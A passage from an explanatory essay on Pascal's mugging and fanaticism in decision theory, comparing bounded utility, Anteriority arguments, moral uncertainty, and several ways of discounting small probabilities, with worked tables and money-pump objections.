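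Still, the assumption about fixed amounts is attractive to anyone who thinks known facts about Egypt are irrelevant, and respecting it has serious drawbacks. Russell considers an agent whose utility for n happy lives is −1/2^n. Its utility is −1 for no lives, −0.5 for one and about −0.001 for ten, approaching 0 but never reaching it. Adding a fixed number of lives to every outcome multiplies all these utilities by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

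But if the same formula covers unhappy lives as negative numbers, utility has no lower limit. A hundred unhappy lives have a utility of about −10^30. The agent would give up one happy life to avoid a 1 in 10^30 chance that someone creates a hundred unhappy ones, so Yudkowsky's mugger could easily exploit it by making threats. Russell proves more generally that, under some further standard assumptions, an agent that ignores known background facts must be reckless about gains or about losses.

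Wilkinson had earlier proposed a related objection based on research into the ancient Indus Valley. An agent that rejects recklessness but ignores known background facts may prefer a gamble while it is uncertain about that civilisation, even though it knows it would stop preferring the gamble whatever the research showed. An agent with utility bounded in both directions avoids this inconsistency because some possible findings would favour the gamble. It therefore has to consider archaeological research when choosing between charities.

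### The same chances for everyone

Another argument against a bound is that, as Kowalczyk's volcano case showed, an agent whose utility levels off will sometimes choose a rescue that gives everyone a worse chance of survival. Kosonen proves more generally that bounded expected utility conflicts with total utilitarianism by favouring prospects that are better for nobody and worse for some.

Tarsney bases what he considers the most compelling argument for recklessness on an even weaker idea, Anteriority. Under Anteriority, two prospects are equally good overall if they give each possible person the same chances of existing and of having each level of welfare. Nobody could have a personal reason to prefer one to the other.

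In a simplified version of his argument, someone draws one of a million numbered tickets, and each ticket brings a different group of 1,000 happy people into existence. There will certainly be 1,000 happy people, and each possible person has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. If instead ticket 1 creates all million groups and every other ticket creates nobody, each person's chances stay the same, so by Anteriority the two prospects are equally good. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion happy people is therefore as good as 1,000 happy people for certain. With more tickets and larger groups, the same reasoning implies that an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough population is better than any sure outcome.

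The million-life agent disagrees, giving the original rules a utility of about 999 and the new rules about 1, although no individual's prospects have changed.

Like Separability, Anteriority runs into problems in infinite cases. Goodsell's *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* (2020) shows that it is inconsistent with central principles about the value of populations. A simple example illustrates a related proof by Tarsney. Someone flips a coin until it lands tails. The table shows how many people exist and whether their lives have a welfare of +1 or −1.

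| First tails | Chance | 1 person | 2 more people | 4 more people | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip 1 | 1/2 | +1 | do not exist | do not exist | +1 |
| Flip 2 | 1/4 | −1 | +1 each | do not exist | +1 |
| Flip 3 | 1/8 | −1 | −1 each | +1 each | +1 |

The pattern continues, with each new group twice the size of the last, and the total is always +1. Reversing every sign makes the total always −1. But each person who might exist is equally likely to have a good life or a bad one, so reversing the signs doesn't change anyone's chances. Anteriority therefore implies that the two prospects are equally good, although one is certain to turn out better than the other.

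A defender of Anteriority could restrict it to prospects with finitely many outcomes, since the argument for recklessness needs only those. Tarsney thinks this would give up the reason for accepting Anteriority, because the idea that only individuals' chances matter applies to infinite cases too. He also doubts that people in different possible futures can be the same person in any morally important sense, as Anteriority requires. Readers who don't share that doubt may still find the finite version persuasive, and the ticket example involves nothing infinite.

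Tarsney therefore adds a finite counterexample, *Great Escape*. A black hole will make the Earth uninhabitable in fifty years, and humanity has the resources to build only one type of starship. Design 1 works only if a certain physical theory is true, and Design 2 works only if a rival theory is true. The theories are equally likely. If the first is true, the universe almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations, though we will almost certainly never meet them. If the second is true, we are probably alone.

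The choice makes no difference to any individual's chances, so Anteriority implies that we should be indifferent between the designs. Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer Design 2, even at some extra cost, because intelligent life would almost certainly survive somewhere, whereas with Design 1 there is about an even chance that it disappears from the universe for good.

This example also weakens the intuition behind the Egyptology argument, because here distant civilisations do seem relevant to what we should do. But it gives only limited support for a bound on utility. Someone might place special value on the survival of at least one civilisation and still think that each additional happy life matters as much as the last. That person would choose Design 2 while keeping an unbounded utility function. The example also doesn't make it easier to believe that relieving poverty matters less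 because distant galaxies are flourishing.

### Uncertainty about the limit

Given these costs, few people could be certain that utility should have a limit. Beckstead and Thomas argue that even a little doubt may bring recklessness back. Suppose an agent is unsure which of several theories of value is true, and each theory ranks prospects by expected utility with its own utility function. Suppose the agent's preferences also satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Under their Pareto assumption, the agent ranks one prospect at least as high as another if every theory it takes seriously does, and strictly higher if at least one of those theories also ranks it strictly higher.

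A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with positive weights. If one function is unbounded and the others increase with the payoff, the sum is unbounded too.

For example, suppose an agent's utility for n happy days is a function that levels off towards a million Utils, plus one millionth of n. If its credence in the mugger is 10^-16, the levelling part adds at most a ten-billionth of a Util to the expected utility of any offer. But if the mugger promises slightly more than 10^22 days, the linear part adds more than the one Util the wallet is worth, so the agent pays. The mugger has to promise only about a million times as many days as he would to an agent whose utility is one Util per day.

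The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing prizes across theories. Suppose there is an even chance that value is bounded. A prize of 10 billion units that pays only if value is unbounded seems better than a prize of 50,000 units that pays only if it is bounded. If value is unbounded, a tiny chance of an infinite prize seems better still, so by transitivity it is also better than the 50,000 units. A commenter objected that this assumes a common scale for theories that may not share one. Beckstead and Thomas's argument avoids the objection because it requires only some positive weight on the unbounded theory, with no prior comparison of units between theories.

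One way to resist is to reject the Pareto assumption. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend My Favourite Theory, a rule that tells an agent to follow the theory it considers most likely and ignore the rest. An agent with 51% credence in bounded utility could then refuse the mugger. But if a new argument lowered that credence to 49% and an unbounded theory became the most likely, the agent would become fully reckless. Other philosophers, such as Brian Weatherson, doubt that any interesting rules govern how preferences should reflect uncertainty about value, in which case someone who is right to accept a bound can act on it without hedging.

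An agent whose limit comes from its own attitude to risk can also reply that theories of value rank only outcomes, and that how to rank gambles is up to the agent. It can then be completely unsure whether value is bounded and still apply a bounded utility function to whatever value turns out to be. None of the theories it takes seriously would be reckless, because none would rank gambles. But the agent must be certain that theories of value leave the ranking of gambles to it. If it gives any credence to a theory on which value is unbounded and agents must maximise expected value, the Pareto assumption and the expected utility axioms make it reckless again.

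## Can small probabilities be ignored consistently?

A limit on utility makes the agent undervalue very large prizes even when they are likely. A more direct response to the mugger is to leave utility unbounded and ignore tiny probabilities when making decisions. Pascal could keep his credence of 1 in 10 quadrillion in the promise but act as if the promise were certainly false. He could still raise that credence if he saw the sky open, whereas no evidence could raise a credence of zero. But an agent that ignores tiny probabilities doesn't maximise expected utility, so it must violate at least one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

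### From Bernoulli to Monton

The idea of ignoring small probabilities is about as old as the St Petersburg game. Nicolaus Bernoulli, the mathematician who proposed the game, wrote in a 1714 letter that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". A player who took his advice would ignore the longest runs of flips and put a modest price on the game.

Later writers proposed specific thresholds below which a probability could be ignored, as Kosonen recounts. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a 56-year-old man will die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that possibility. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the chances of dying within a day at ages 47 and 37, because he thought nobody would worry about it.

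Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have revived the idea. Smith argued in 2014 that a rational agent may ignore small enough probabilities, and Monton argued in 2019 that it must. Monton, who named the practice Nicolausian discounting, sets his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of 50 tails in a row, though he thinks people may set their own within reason. Smith mainly wanted a definite value for the Pasadena game. He lets the threshold vary from case to case, and when a gamble has finitely many outcomes, the threshold may be lower than the probability of any of them. The mugger's offer has finitely many outcomes, so Smith's version may not give Pascal a reason to refuse.

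Yoaav Isaacs argued in 2016 that probabilities cannot be rationally neglected, and Pietro Cibinel criticized discounting small probabilities in *A Dilemma for Nicolausian Discounting* (2023). How serious the difficulties are depends on what the agent ignores, since "ignore small probabilities" can mean several things.

### Outcomes, states and tails

In the simplest version, the agent ignores every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and calculates expected utility from those.

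In another version, the agent ignores improbable states of the world. A state, such as "the mugger is honest" or "the mugger is lying", determines what each option would yield. The agent deletes every state whose probability is below the threshold, rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1, and compares the options across those states.

Beckstead and Thomas formulate a third version, tail discounting, as a more defensible form of the view. The agent ranks an option's outcomes from worst to best. An outcome is in the upper tail if the chance of getting something at least that good is below the threshold, and in the lower tail if the chance of getting something at least that bad is below it. The agent then calculates expected utility assuming the outcome is in neither tail. More precisely, the agent trims the same amount of probability from each end, so an outcome on the boundary may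 lose only part of its probability.

Under all three versions, Bostrom's Pascal should keep his wallet if he uses Monton's threshold. The reward's probability is 1 in 10 quadrillion, which is below the threshold, so he ignores it, and handing over his wallet would lose him 1 Util for nothing.

The versions lead to different choices if Pascal already thinks he might receive a reward that large. Suppose he thinks he has a 1% chance of an afterlife as good as the mugger's prize, whether or not he pays. An outcome that good is then neither improbable nor in the upper tail. Paying raises its probability by about 1 in 10 quadrillion, which is worth nearly 100 Utils, so an agent that ignores only improbable outcomes or tails pays. An agent that ignores improbable states still refuses, because it ignores the state in which the mugger is honest.

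The same difference appears in Tarsney's choice between adding one unit to whatever happens and very slightly raising a roughly even chance of a million units. Neither outcome is improbable or in a tail, so the first and third versions favour raising the chance. But raising it makes a difference only in a state with a probability of two in a million, so an agent that ignores states that improbable takes the sure unit. Only the version about states protects against shifts.

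Tail discounting can also protect Pascal in the afterlife case if he applies it to the changes that paying would make rather than to final outcomes. But he then ignores uncertainty about whatever he cannot affect. Kosonen notes, drawing on Wilkinson's work, that a rule that ignores this uncertainty and avoids recklessness must sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

### One outcome or many?

To ignore improbable outcomes, an agent has to decide what counts as one outcome. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that the devil offers a one-half chance of ten years of happy life. If "ten years of happy life" is a single outcome, the offer is very attractive. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If the agent counts each way separately, it ignores them all and sees no value in the offer.

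Kosonen considers treating two outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. This removes irrelevant details, such as which shirt the agent wears on a given Tuesday, but small differences in value can cause the same problem. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the devil's offer is equally likely to bring ten years of life, ten years and a day, and so on up to ten years and 99 days. Each length has a probability of 0.5%, so the agent ignores all 100 of them, although there is a 50% chance that one of them will occur.

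As with a probability floor, every possible result can fall below the threshold. Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a randomly chosen whole number of dollars, from −1 up to some large maximum. If the maximum is 998, there are 1,000 equally likely results, and an agent with a threshold of 1% ignores them all. Yet the game pays $498.50 on average, and the player can't lose more than a dollar.

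The agent could instead stop ignoring outcomes once their total probability reaches the threshold. Pruss objects that this doesn't settle which outcomes to ignore. In the $998 version, the agent would ignore ten results. Ignoring the ten lowest raises the average to $503.50, while ignoring the ten highest lowers it to $493.50, so whether the game is worth $500 depends on an arbitrary choice.

Lowering the threshold would help in this game, but not in one where a dart can land on any point of a board, because each point has a probability of zero. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests grouping neighbouring outcomes until each group is probable enough to count. This gives sensible results when the outcomes in a group are nearly equal in value. When they aren't, the result depends heavily on how wide the groups are. Pascal might put the mugger's quadrillions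 of days in a group of their own and ignore them, or he might group them with every life longer than expected and have to count them, since that group is not improbable at all.

Practical risks raise the same difficulty. A summary of another of Kosonen's papers, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts extinction caused by an asteroid on 4 January 2055 with extinction caused by a pandemic at some point this century. A narrow enough description can make the probability of almost any danger negligible, including many dangers whose probability is not negligible when they are described broadly.

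Tail discounting largely avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the outcomes. If ten years of happy life is split into 100 slightly different lengths, all of them still rank above immediate death, and their total probability is unchanged. In Pruss's game, an agent with a threshold of 1% trims the ten lowest and ten highest results, and the average stays at $498.50.

### Dominance and tie-breaking

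An agent that ignores improbable outcomes is indifferent between having no lottery ticket and having a free one with a tiny chance of winning a million dollars. But the ticket can't leave the agent worse off and might make it rich, so the agent should prefer having the ticket.

The usual repair is to use small probabilities only to break ties. The agent first compares options while ignoring improbable outcomes. If the options are equal, it compares their ordinary expected utilities, counting every outcome. This agent takes the free ticket. It still won't pay the mugger, because paying is 1 Util worse than refusing in the first comparison.

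Kosonen shows that this repair is not enough. In her example, the threshold is 3% and each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

| | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Prospect B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

B is never worse than A and is sometimes better. But the chance of $100 is below the threshold in both prospects, so the agent ignores it. That leaves A with a 50% chance of $10 out of a remaining 99%, worth about $5.05, and B with a 49% chance of $10 out of a remaining 98%, worth $5. The agent therefore prefers A, and the tie-breaker doesn't apply because the values differ. In effect, the agent penalises B for paying more than $10 in the second column.

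If the agent ignores improbable states, it disregards the two middle columns for both prospects. A and B then tie, and the tie-breaker correctly favours B. But this method can produce circular preferences. In another of Kosonen's examples, a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the agent ignores any state with a probability below 2%.

| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
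| Prospect A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Prospect B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Prospect C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When the agent compares A with B, numbers 1 and 2 form a single state, because A pays the same on both and so does B. That state has a probability of 2%, so the agent includes it, and A has the higher value, $20 against $10. When the agent compares B with C, number 1 is a separate state and the agent ignores it, so B has the higher value, $10 against $1. When it compares C with A, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states because C pays differently on them. The agent ignores both, and C has the higher value, $1 against nothing. It therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

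The agent could avoid the circle by dividing up the states once, using all the available options. It would then ignore numbers 1 and 2 and choose B. But it would switch to A if C became unavailable, even though it would not have chosen C. It could instead compare each option separately with doing nothing, but that brings back the dominance mistake in the first table.

Tail discounting with a tie-breaker handles both examples. In the first, the agent trims 3% from each end of each prospect. A and B are then worth the same, about $5.11, and the tie-breaker favours B. In the second, each prospect has a fixed value that doesn't depend on the alternatives, so the agent's preferences can't go in a circle. This is the most promising of the three versions for discounting small probabilities consistently, but it still violates independence.

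### A plan that reverses

Suppose an agent ignores probabilities below 1%. It can have 10 units of utility for certain or a 50% chance of 30. Neither probability is small enough to ignore, so it takes the gamble, which has an expected utility of 15.

Now suppose the agent has to plan ahead, and there is only a 1.5% chance that it will face this choice. Otherwise it gets nothing. If it plans to gamble, its overall chance of winning 30 is half of 1.5%, or 0.75%, which it ignores. If it plans to take the sure 10, its overall chance of getting 10 is 1.5%, which it counts.

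| | Chance of winning | Value when the agent ignores anything below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble on 30, choosing now | 50% | 15 |
| Take 10, choosing now | 100% | 10 |
| Gamble on 30, planning ahead | 0.75% | 0 |
| Take 10, planning ahead | 1.5% | 0.15 |

The agent therefore plans to take the 10, although it would gamble if the choice arose. This reversal violates Independence, because both plans mix the original options with the same 98.5% chance of nothing. Under tail discounting the numbers differ slightly, but the ranking reverses in the same way.

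An agent that ignores improbable states does not reverse its preference in this example. Winning and losing the gamble each have an overall probability of 0.75%, so the agent ignores both and the tie-breaker favours the gamble. But its preference does reverse if the gamble is a 30% chance of 100. The agent then ignores winning, which has an overall probability of 0.45%, but counts losing, which has an overall probability of 1.05%.

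### Paying to keep a ticket

Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, argues that others can exploit agents that ignore small probabilities. Suppose the agent owns a ticket with a 1.5% chance of paying 10. A dealer tells it that if the ticket wins, he will offer to exchange the 10 for a half chance of 30. The agent knows it would accept, so it sees its ticket as a 0.75% chance of 30, which it considers worthless. The dealer then offers not to propose the exchange if the agent pays him 0.01, and the agent pays. It has spent money to keep a ticket it could have kept for free by turning down both offers.

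The agent could avoid this trap by ignoring its later choices, but the dealer could then reverse the order of the trades. He first gives the agent a 0.75% chance of 30. The agent pays to swap this for a 1.5% chance of 10, and if it wins the 10, it pays again to swap that for a 50% chance of 30. It ends up with the same chance of 30 it started with, minus the fees.

Agents that maximise expected utility with an unbounded utility function can also suffer avoidable losses, as Lin did in Long Beach. But her loss required a St Petersburg game, whereas the agent who discounts small probabilities loses money with only two modest prizes and a handful of outcomes. Anyone who abandons unbounded utility because of Lin's loss therefore has little reason to prefer small-probability discounting.

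A better defence is to make a plan and stick to it. The agent would decide at the start to take the 10, refuse the dealer's offer if the ticket won, and pay nothing. Kosonen accepts that this works here but argues that the same policy is disastrous when losses are possible.

Suppose the agent has a 98% chance of gaining 1 unit without having to make a choice. In the remaining 2% of cases, it must choose between gaining nothing and taking a gamble with a 49% chance of losing a million and a 51% chance of gaining 1. If offered that gamble directly, it would refuse. But when it plans ahead, the overall chance of the loss is only 0.98%, so it ignores the loss and considers only the slightly higher chance of gaining 1. It therefore plans to gamble. If the 2% case arises and it keeps to its plan, it accepts a nearly even chance of losing a million for a similar chance of gaining 1. It would do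 the same for any larger finite loss.

Refusing to be bound by plans only partly answers the objection, because the agent would still initially choose to lock in the gamble if it could. A defender of ignoring small probabilities might reply that the risk of loss really is negligible at the outset, and that calling the choice irrational assumes what Kosonen has to prove. This reply has some force against the complaint about locking in, but it does not explain why the agent should later carry out a plan it can see is terrible.

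### Risks that add up

Small risks also become large when people repeat them. Suppose an act has a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone and brings a small benefit. An agent with a threshold above one in a million ignores the danger each time. If it performs the act a million times, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death is

1 − 0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

Even Buffon's example is less reassuring than it looks, because someone who took an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death every day for thirty years would have about a two-in-three chance of dying from it.

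The risks can also fall on different people. Kosonen imagines someone firing into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a moment's excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible. If everyone ignores that chance, each person has reason to welcome the shot, even though the bullet will probably hit someone.

Isaacs's 2016 objection also concerns a series of choices, and Smith and Monton both answer that an agent should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. Considered as one plan, the million acts have a 63% chance of causing a death, which the agent can't ignore. This reply is natural, since few people think a factory may release a poison merely because each gram is unlikely to hurt anyone.

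But the agent must then decide which choices to group together. If its threshold is 1%, it may plan to perform the one-in-a-million act 10,000 times, because the total risk is about 0.995%. If it plans to do so 11,000 times, the total is about 1.09%, and it can no longer ignore the risk. Whether today's act is acceptable can therefore depend on how many similar acts the agent expects to perform years from now. The reply also doesn't prevent the losses to the dealer, who offers two different trades instead of repeating one.

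Grouping choices can also lead Pascal to pay muggers he would refuse one at a time. Suppose he expects to meet six muggers in his life, each with an independent 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being honest. The chance that at least one is honest is about 6 in 10 quadrillion, just above Monton's threshold of 5 in 10 quadrillion. If Pascal judges his six decisions together, he can no longer ignore that possibility. Always paying means giving up 6 Utils for an expected 600, so he pays all six muggers.

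With a higher threshold, Pascal would need to expect many more muggings, or to consider other people's choices as well as his own. Kosonen supports the latter with an example in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and there are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody launches and the asteroid hits, though launching together would almost certainly have stopped it. The operators avoid disaster if each considers the chance that the group will succeed.

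A commenter on the forum summary of Kosonen's paper objects that someone who cares only about consequences has no reason to consider the group, because an operator controls one launch and what matters to such a person is the difference that launch makes. An expected utility maximiser avoids this difficulty by giving each launch's small chance of success its full weight. Considering the group also makes a person's decision depend on strangers' choices, even when those strangers are far away and their chances of success are unrelated to that person's own. An operator with the only defence system on Earth would not launch it at the asteroid, but would launch the same system, with the same chance of success, if enough others were launching theirs.

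### Just above the threshold

The threshold itself would remain a problem even if the agent could settle what to ignore and how to group its choices. Beckstead and Thomas show that tail discounting implies "threshold timidity": a prize with a probability below the threshold is never better than a prize with a probability above it, however much larger the first prize is and however close the two probabilities are. For instance, a chance of creating 10^80 good lives is no better than a chance of creating one if the first chance is a trillionth of a percent below the threshold and the second is a trillionth of a percent above it.

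An agent with bounded utility also refuses some excellent trades, but it does so because the larger prize adds little to what it already has. An agent that ignores probabilities below a threshold may refuse a prize it values vastly more, even though the two chances are practically indistinguishable. It would therefore pay a substantial sum to raise its chance from just below the threshold to just above it. Kosonen regards this as less troubling than paying the dealer to stay away, because the agent at least gets a slightly better chance for its money.

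The agent's utility is still unbounded above the threshold, so ignoring small probabilities gives it little protection against the devil's deals. Suppose utility is proportional to years of life and the agent ignores outcomes with a probability below 1%. It accepts the first 4,602 trades and refuses the next, when its chance of surviving the night is barely 1%. The logarithmic agent, which ignored nothing, stopped when its chance was about 37%. With Monton's threshold, the agent would accept more than 35,000 trades and almost certainly die.

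Bostrom's mugger is in a similar position. Pascal's credence in the promise is a fifth of Monton's threshold, so the mugger only needs to become slightly more than five times as credible. A modest trick might be enough, if honest Operators are more likely than frauds to be able to perform it. Once Pascal's credence passes 5 in 10 quadrillion, the original offer of 1,000 quadrillion happy days is worth about 500 Utils, and Pascal hands over his wallet. If his wallet were worth more, the mugger could raise the reward without limit, as long as Pascal's credence stayed above the threshold.

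A higher threshold would make the mugger's task harder but would also make the agent careless about ordinary dangers. With Buffon's threshold, the agent would accept a 1-in-20,000 chance of death for a penny, at least if it considered that choice on its own. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that any threshold could rule out every objectionable long shot without also ruling out reasonable precautions. They allow that a vague threshold might help, since it is also vague which long shots are objectionable.

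The agent could also reduce the weight of probabilities gradually as they approach the threshold, rather than all at once, which would make the jump smaller. But if a probability keeps any fixed positive weight, a large enough promised reward can still outweigh the loss of the wallet.

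## What could justify ignoring small probabilities?

Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, an outcome counts in proportion to its probability, so an agent cannot ignore every probability below some threshold. Suppose an agent is indifferent between 1 Util for certain and an even chance of 2 Utils, between 2 Utils and an even chance of 4, and so on. The independence axiom allows it to make these exchanges inside a larger gamble, so 1 Util is as good as a 1/4 chance of 4 Utils, a 1/8 chance of 8, and eventually a 1 in 2^51 chance of 2^51. Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion falls between 1 in 2^50 and 1 in 2^51. An agent that adopts it accepts the first fifty exchanges but refuses the fifty-first, even though it considers an exchange of 2^50 Utils for an even chance of 2^51 fair when offered on its own.

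A critic can conclude that a threshold replaces expected utility theory instead of repairing it. People can find the four axioms convincing without having heard of Pascal's Mugging, but the only reason for the threshold seems to be that it lets Pascal refuse to pay. If so, adopting it is no better than lowering one's credence in the mugger's promise just to avoid paying.

How much this matters depends on who is using the threshold. Someone with little time and unreliable estimates might use it as a rule of thumb, and expected utility theory can recommend rules of thumb. An ideal agent, which knows its own credences and calculates without effort, doesn't need them. If it should also ignore small probabilities, the reason must be different.

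### Saving time

Suppose someone hears about a scheme that has at most a one-in-ten-billion chance of working and would bring at most a million Utils. If they ignore it, they lose at most 0.0001 Utils in expectation, which is probably less than they would lose by thinking about it. An expected utility maximiser should ignore schemes like this.

The calculation relies on the limit of a million Utils. Let t be the cost of thinking about an offer, and let p(n), U(n) and c again be the agent's credence in promise n, the promise's utility and the price. Refusing without thought is the better habit only if

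p(n) × U(n) < c + t.

If this holds for every promise, the rule of thumb adds little protection, because the agent is already immune to the mugger's offers or could never gain enough by paying to justify the effort of thinking about them. If it fails for some promise, then under expected utility theory the agent should make an exception to the rule for that promise, and the mugger can choose to make it.

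Unreliable estimates don't justify the rule either. In Russell's dialogue, Pascal's estimates are typically wrong by about three orders of magnitude. If he estimates the probability that a mugger is honest at 10^-20, his estimate is probably too low, so he should raise it, and rounding it down to zero would make his error worse. Russell has him raise it about 1,500-fold, but a correct average over the possible probabilities would raise it nearly a million-fold.

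A commenter on Kaj Sotala's blog post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* suggests one in ten billion as a natural threshold, below which there is little reason to worry about a probability. The commenter reasons that of the roughly ten billion people alive, at least one presumably has experiences with no connection to reality, and nobody can be sure of not being that person. Another commenter replies that people can set aside the possibility of undetectable madness because they can't tell which choices would turn out well if they were mad. This reply also undermines the threshold, because if madness favours neither paying nor refusing, it doesn't affect the comparison between them, and Pascal still has almost exactly the same chance of being sane and meeting an honest mugger.

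### Limits on precision

Nicholas Smith, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014), offers a reason meant to apply to fully rational decisions. He argues that decision-making is a practical activity, and that no practical activity can require infinite precision. Any decision must therefore have some tolerance within which the agent has done everything rationality requires, so the agent may ignore outcomes whose probabilities are small enough.

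This is plausible for the Pasadena game, whose infinitely many outcomes nobody could work through one by one. It is less convincing for the mugger, since Pascal doesn't need infinite precision to compare two options with two possible outcomes each. Whether an error is tolerable also depends on its effect. An error of a tenth of a millimetre makes no difference to how well a table stands, but it might ruin a watch. An expected utility maximiser needs to get the total expected utility roughly right, and leaving out the mugger's promise changes that total by a hundred times the value of Pascal's wallet. A tolerance based only on probability can therefore allow enormous errors.

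### Living only once

Monton defends ignoring small probabilities on the grounds that people live only once. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), he argues that expected utility maximisers can needlessly end up "poor and on death's door" by chasing tiny chances of vast rewards, which would make up for their losses but almost certainly never arrive.

One common defence of expected utility is weak when probabilities are tiny. The defence is that if someone takes the same gamble many times, the average result is very likely to be close to the expected value, so maximising expected utility is very likely to be the best policy in the long run. But a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance needs something like 10 quadrillion attempts to pay off, which would take more than 300 million years at one attempt per second.

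Kosonen shows that a long life may not help. In her story, Satan promises Pascal an astronomical number of happy planets if a biased coin lands heads. Each time it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers terribly for fifty years, and then Satan returns with the same offer. He can return 20 million times, but the chance of the coin ever landing heads is less than one in a googolplex. Accepting every offer maximises expected utility, but it almost certainly leads to a billion years of agony. If people should follow whatever policy is overwhelmingly likely to turn out best, Pascal should refuse.

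However, the argument from the axioms doesn't rely on the long run. The axioms are conditions on an agent's preferences now, and an agent with one decision left to make can satisfy them all. If Monton's point is simply that some gambles happen only once, it would also apply to larger probabilities. A patient may face a risky operation only once, but this is no reason to ignore a 10% chance of dying from it. To single out tiny probabilities, Monton has to add that an agent may ignore what almost certainly won't happen to it, which is the claim he needs to justify.

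In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao draws the opposite conclusion from the fact that choices come in series. He argues that all but the most risk-averse agents would prefer to maximize expected value consistently across a long series of moral decisions, and that this preference should guide each decision. This is persuasive for a donor whose gifts each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of success. It is much less persuasive against Monton's view of the mugger, because no human series of decisions is long enough for chances of 10^-16 to even out.

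### What a lifetime makes likely

Sotala tries to derive a threshold from this limit. Suppose someone offers to create 10^100 happy lives, with a 10^-21 chance of doing so. A person who accepted one such deal every second for sixty years would make about 1.9 billion deals and have a 2 in a trillion chance of ever seeing one succeed. Sotala proposes multiplying the probability by the number of similar deals the agent could make in its life, and ignoring the probability if the result is less than some number R. The example in the post sets R at 1 and gives the agent 1,000 units of time.

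| Action | Time needed | Chance of success | Expected utility per attempt | Expected successes in a lifetime | Lifetime utility under Sotala's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 in 3 | 2 | 333 | 2,000 |
| B | 3 | 1 in 100 trillion | 10^(Graham's number) | About 3 in a trillion | 0 |
| C | 5 | 1 in 100 | 20 | 2 | 4,000 |

Graham's number is far too large to write out even as a tower of exponents, so an ordinary expected utility maximiser would spend its whole life on B, whereas Sotala's agent chooses C.

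This rule is attractive because the threshold comes from a fact about the agent's situation. But Sotala admits having no principled way to set R, and says that 1 is probably too high because people would then stop wearing seat belts. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100, so with an R of 0.001 people would still wear them. One commenter complains that anyone who lowers R for this reason is just declaring where to stop worrying.

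An R of 0.001 still leaves the agent open to what the same commenter calls the Inverse Lottery. Ten thousand people take a ticket. One of them, chosen at random, must pay $20,000 and the rest receive $1 each, so the organiser makes $10,001. If this is the only such offer in a person's life, the expected number of losses is 0.0001, so Sotala's agent ignores the risk and takes a ticket.

It is also unclear whether the rule should apply to one person's lifetime or to those of the whole species, a question Sotala raises. A person who took one deal per second for sixty years, each with Pascal's odds of 10^-16, could expect about 0.0000002 successes. Eight billion people doing the same could expect about 1,500. With R at 1, Pascal should refuse the mugger if he considers only himself and pay if he considers everybody.

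Another commenter defends the general approach by arguing that some threshold must give the agent the best median outcome, the one that half of its possible lives exceed. A policy of paying muggers does badly on this test. But the median doesn't depend on how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are, so an agent that cared only about its median outcome would accept a 40% chance of an early death to make the rest of its possible lives slightly better.

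### Acting on knowledge

Frank Hong's *Know Your Way Out of St. Petersburg* (2024) takes a different approach, developing a decision theory in which whatever an agent knows has a probability of 1. This excludes the largest St Petersburg prizes. If Pascal knows that the mugger will not deliver 1,000 quadrillion happy days, he can treat the promise as certainly false.

Ignoring possibilities because we know they are false has two advantages over using a bare probability threshold. First, the idea that people should act on what they know is familiar from everyday life, independently of Pascal's mugging. Second, if Pascal saw the sky open, he would no longer know that the mugger was lying, so he could change his mind.

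But the mugger may be able to deprive Pascal of his knowledge by promising more. Some philosophers hold that whether a person knows something depends partly on what is at stake, a view called pragmatic encroachment. For example, someone might know that a shop is open when deciding whether to go for a walk, but not when a life depends on getting medicine there. Hong's approach works only if raising the stakes can't take away Pascal's knowledge.

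An appeal to knowledge also has to say whether people can know that a lottery ticket will lose. Many philosophers deny this, even when the odds against winning are enormous. If they are right, Pascal may be immune to the mugger's offers because he knows the mugger is lying, but still be reckless about lotteries. If people can know that a ticket will lose, Kosonen argues, there must be some probability, perhaps a vague one that varies with context, at which winning becomes unlikely enough for them to know this, which brings back the threshold.

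Kosonen describes a further problem, which she and Francis develop in joint work. Ticket A pays a great prize if its owner guesses all seven lottery numbers. Ticket B pays a modest prize for guessing at least five. The agent owns B, and it knows that A would lose but doesn't know that B will. If it guesses five numbers correctly, it will no longer know that A would lose, so it will gladly exchange B for A. The agent can foresee this, but it now considers A worthless, so it pays a dealer not to offer the exchange. It could have kept B for nothing, as in the case of the dealer who exploited small-probability discounting.

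The agent would avoid this loss if knowing something always meant knowing that one knows it. Then it could not know that A will lose while leaving open that evidence will destroy that knowledge. Either it would not know that A will lose, or it would also know that it won't guess five numbers. This principle about knowledge is controversial, so a theory of choice that depends on it is controversial too.

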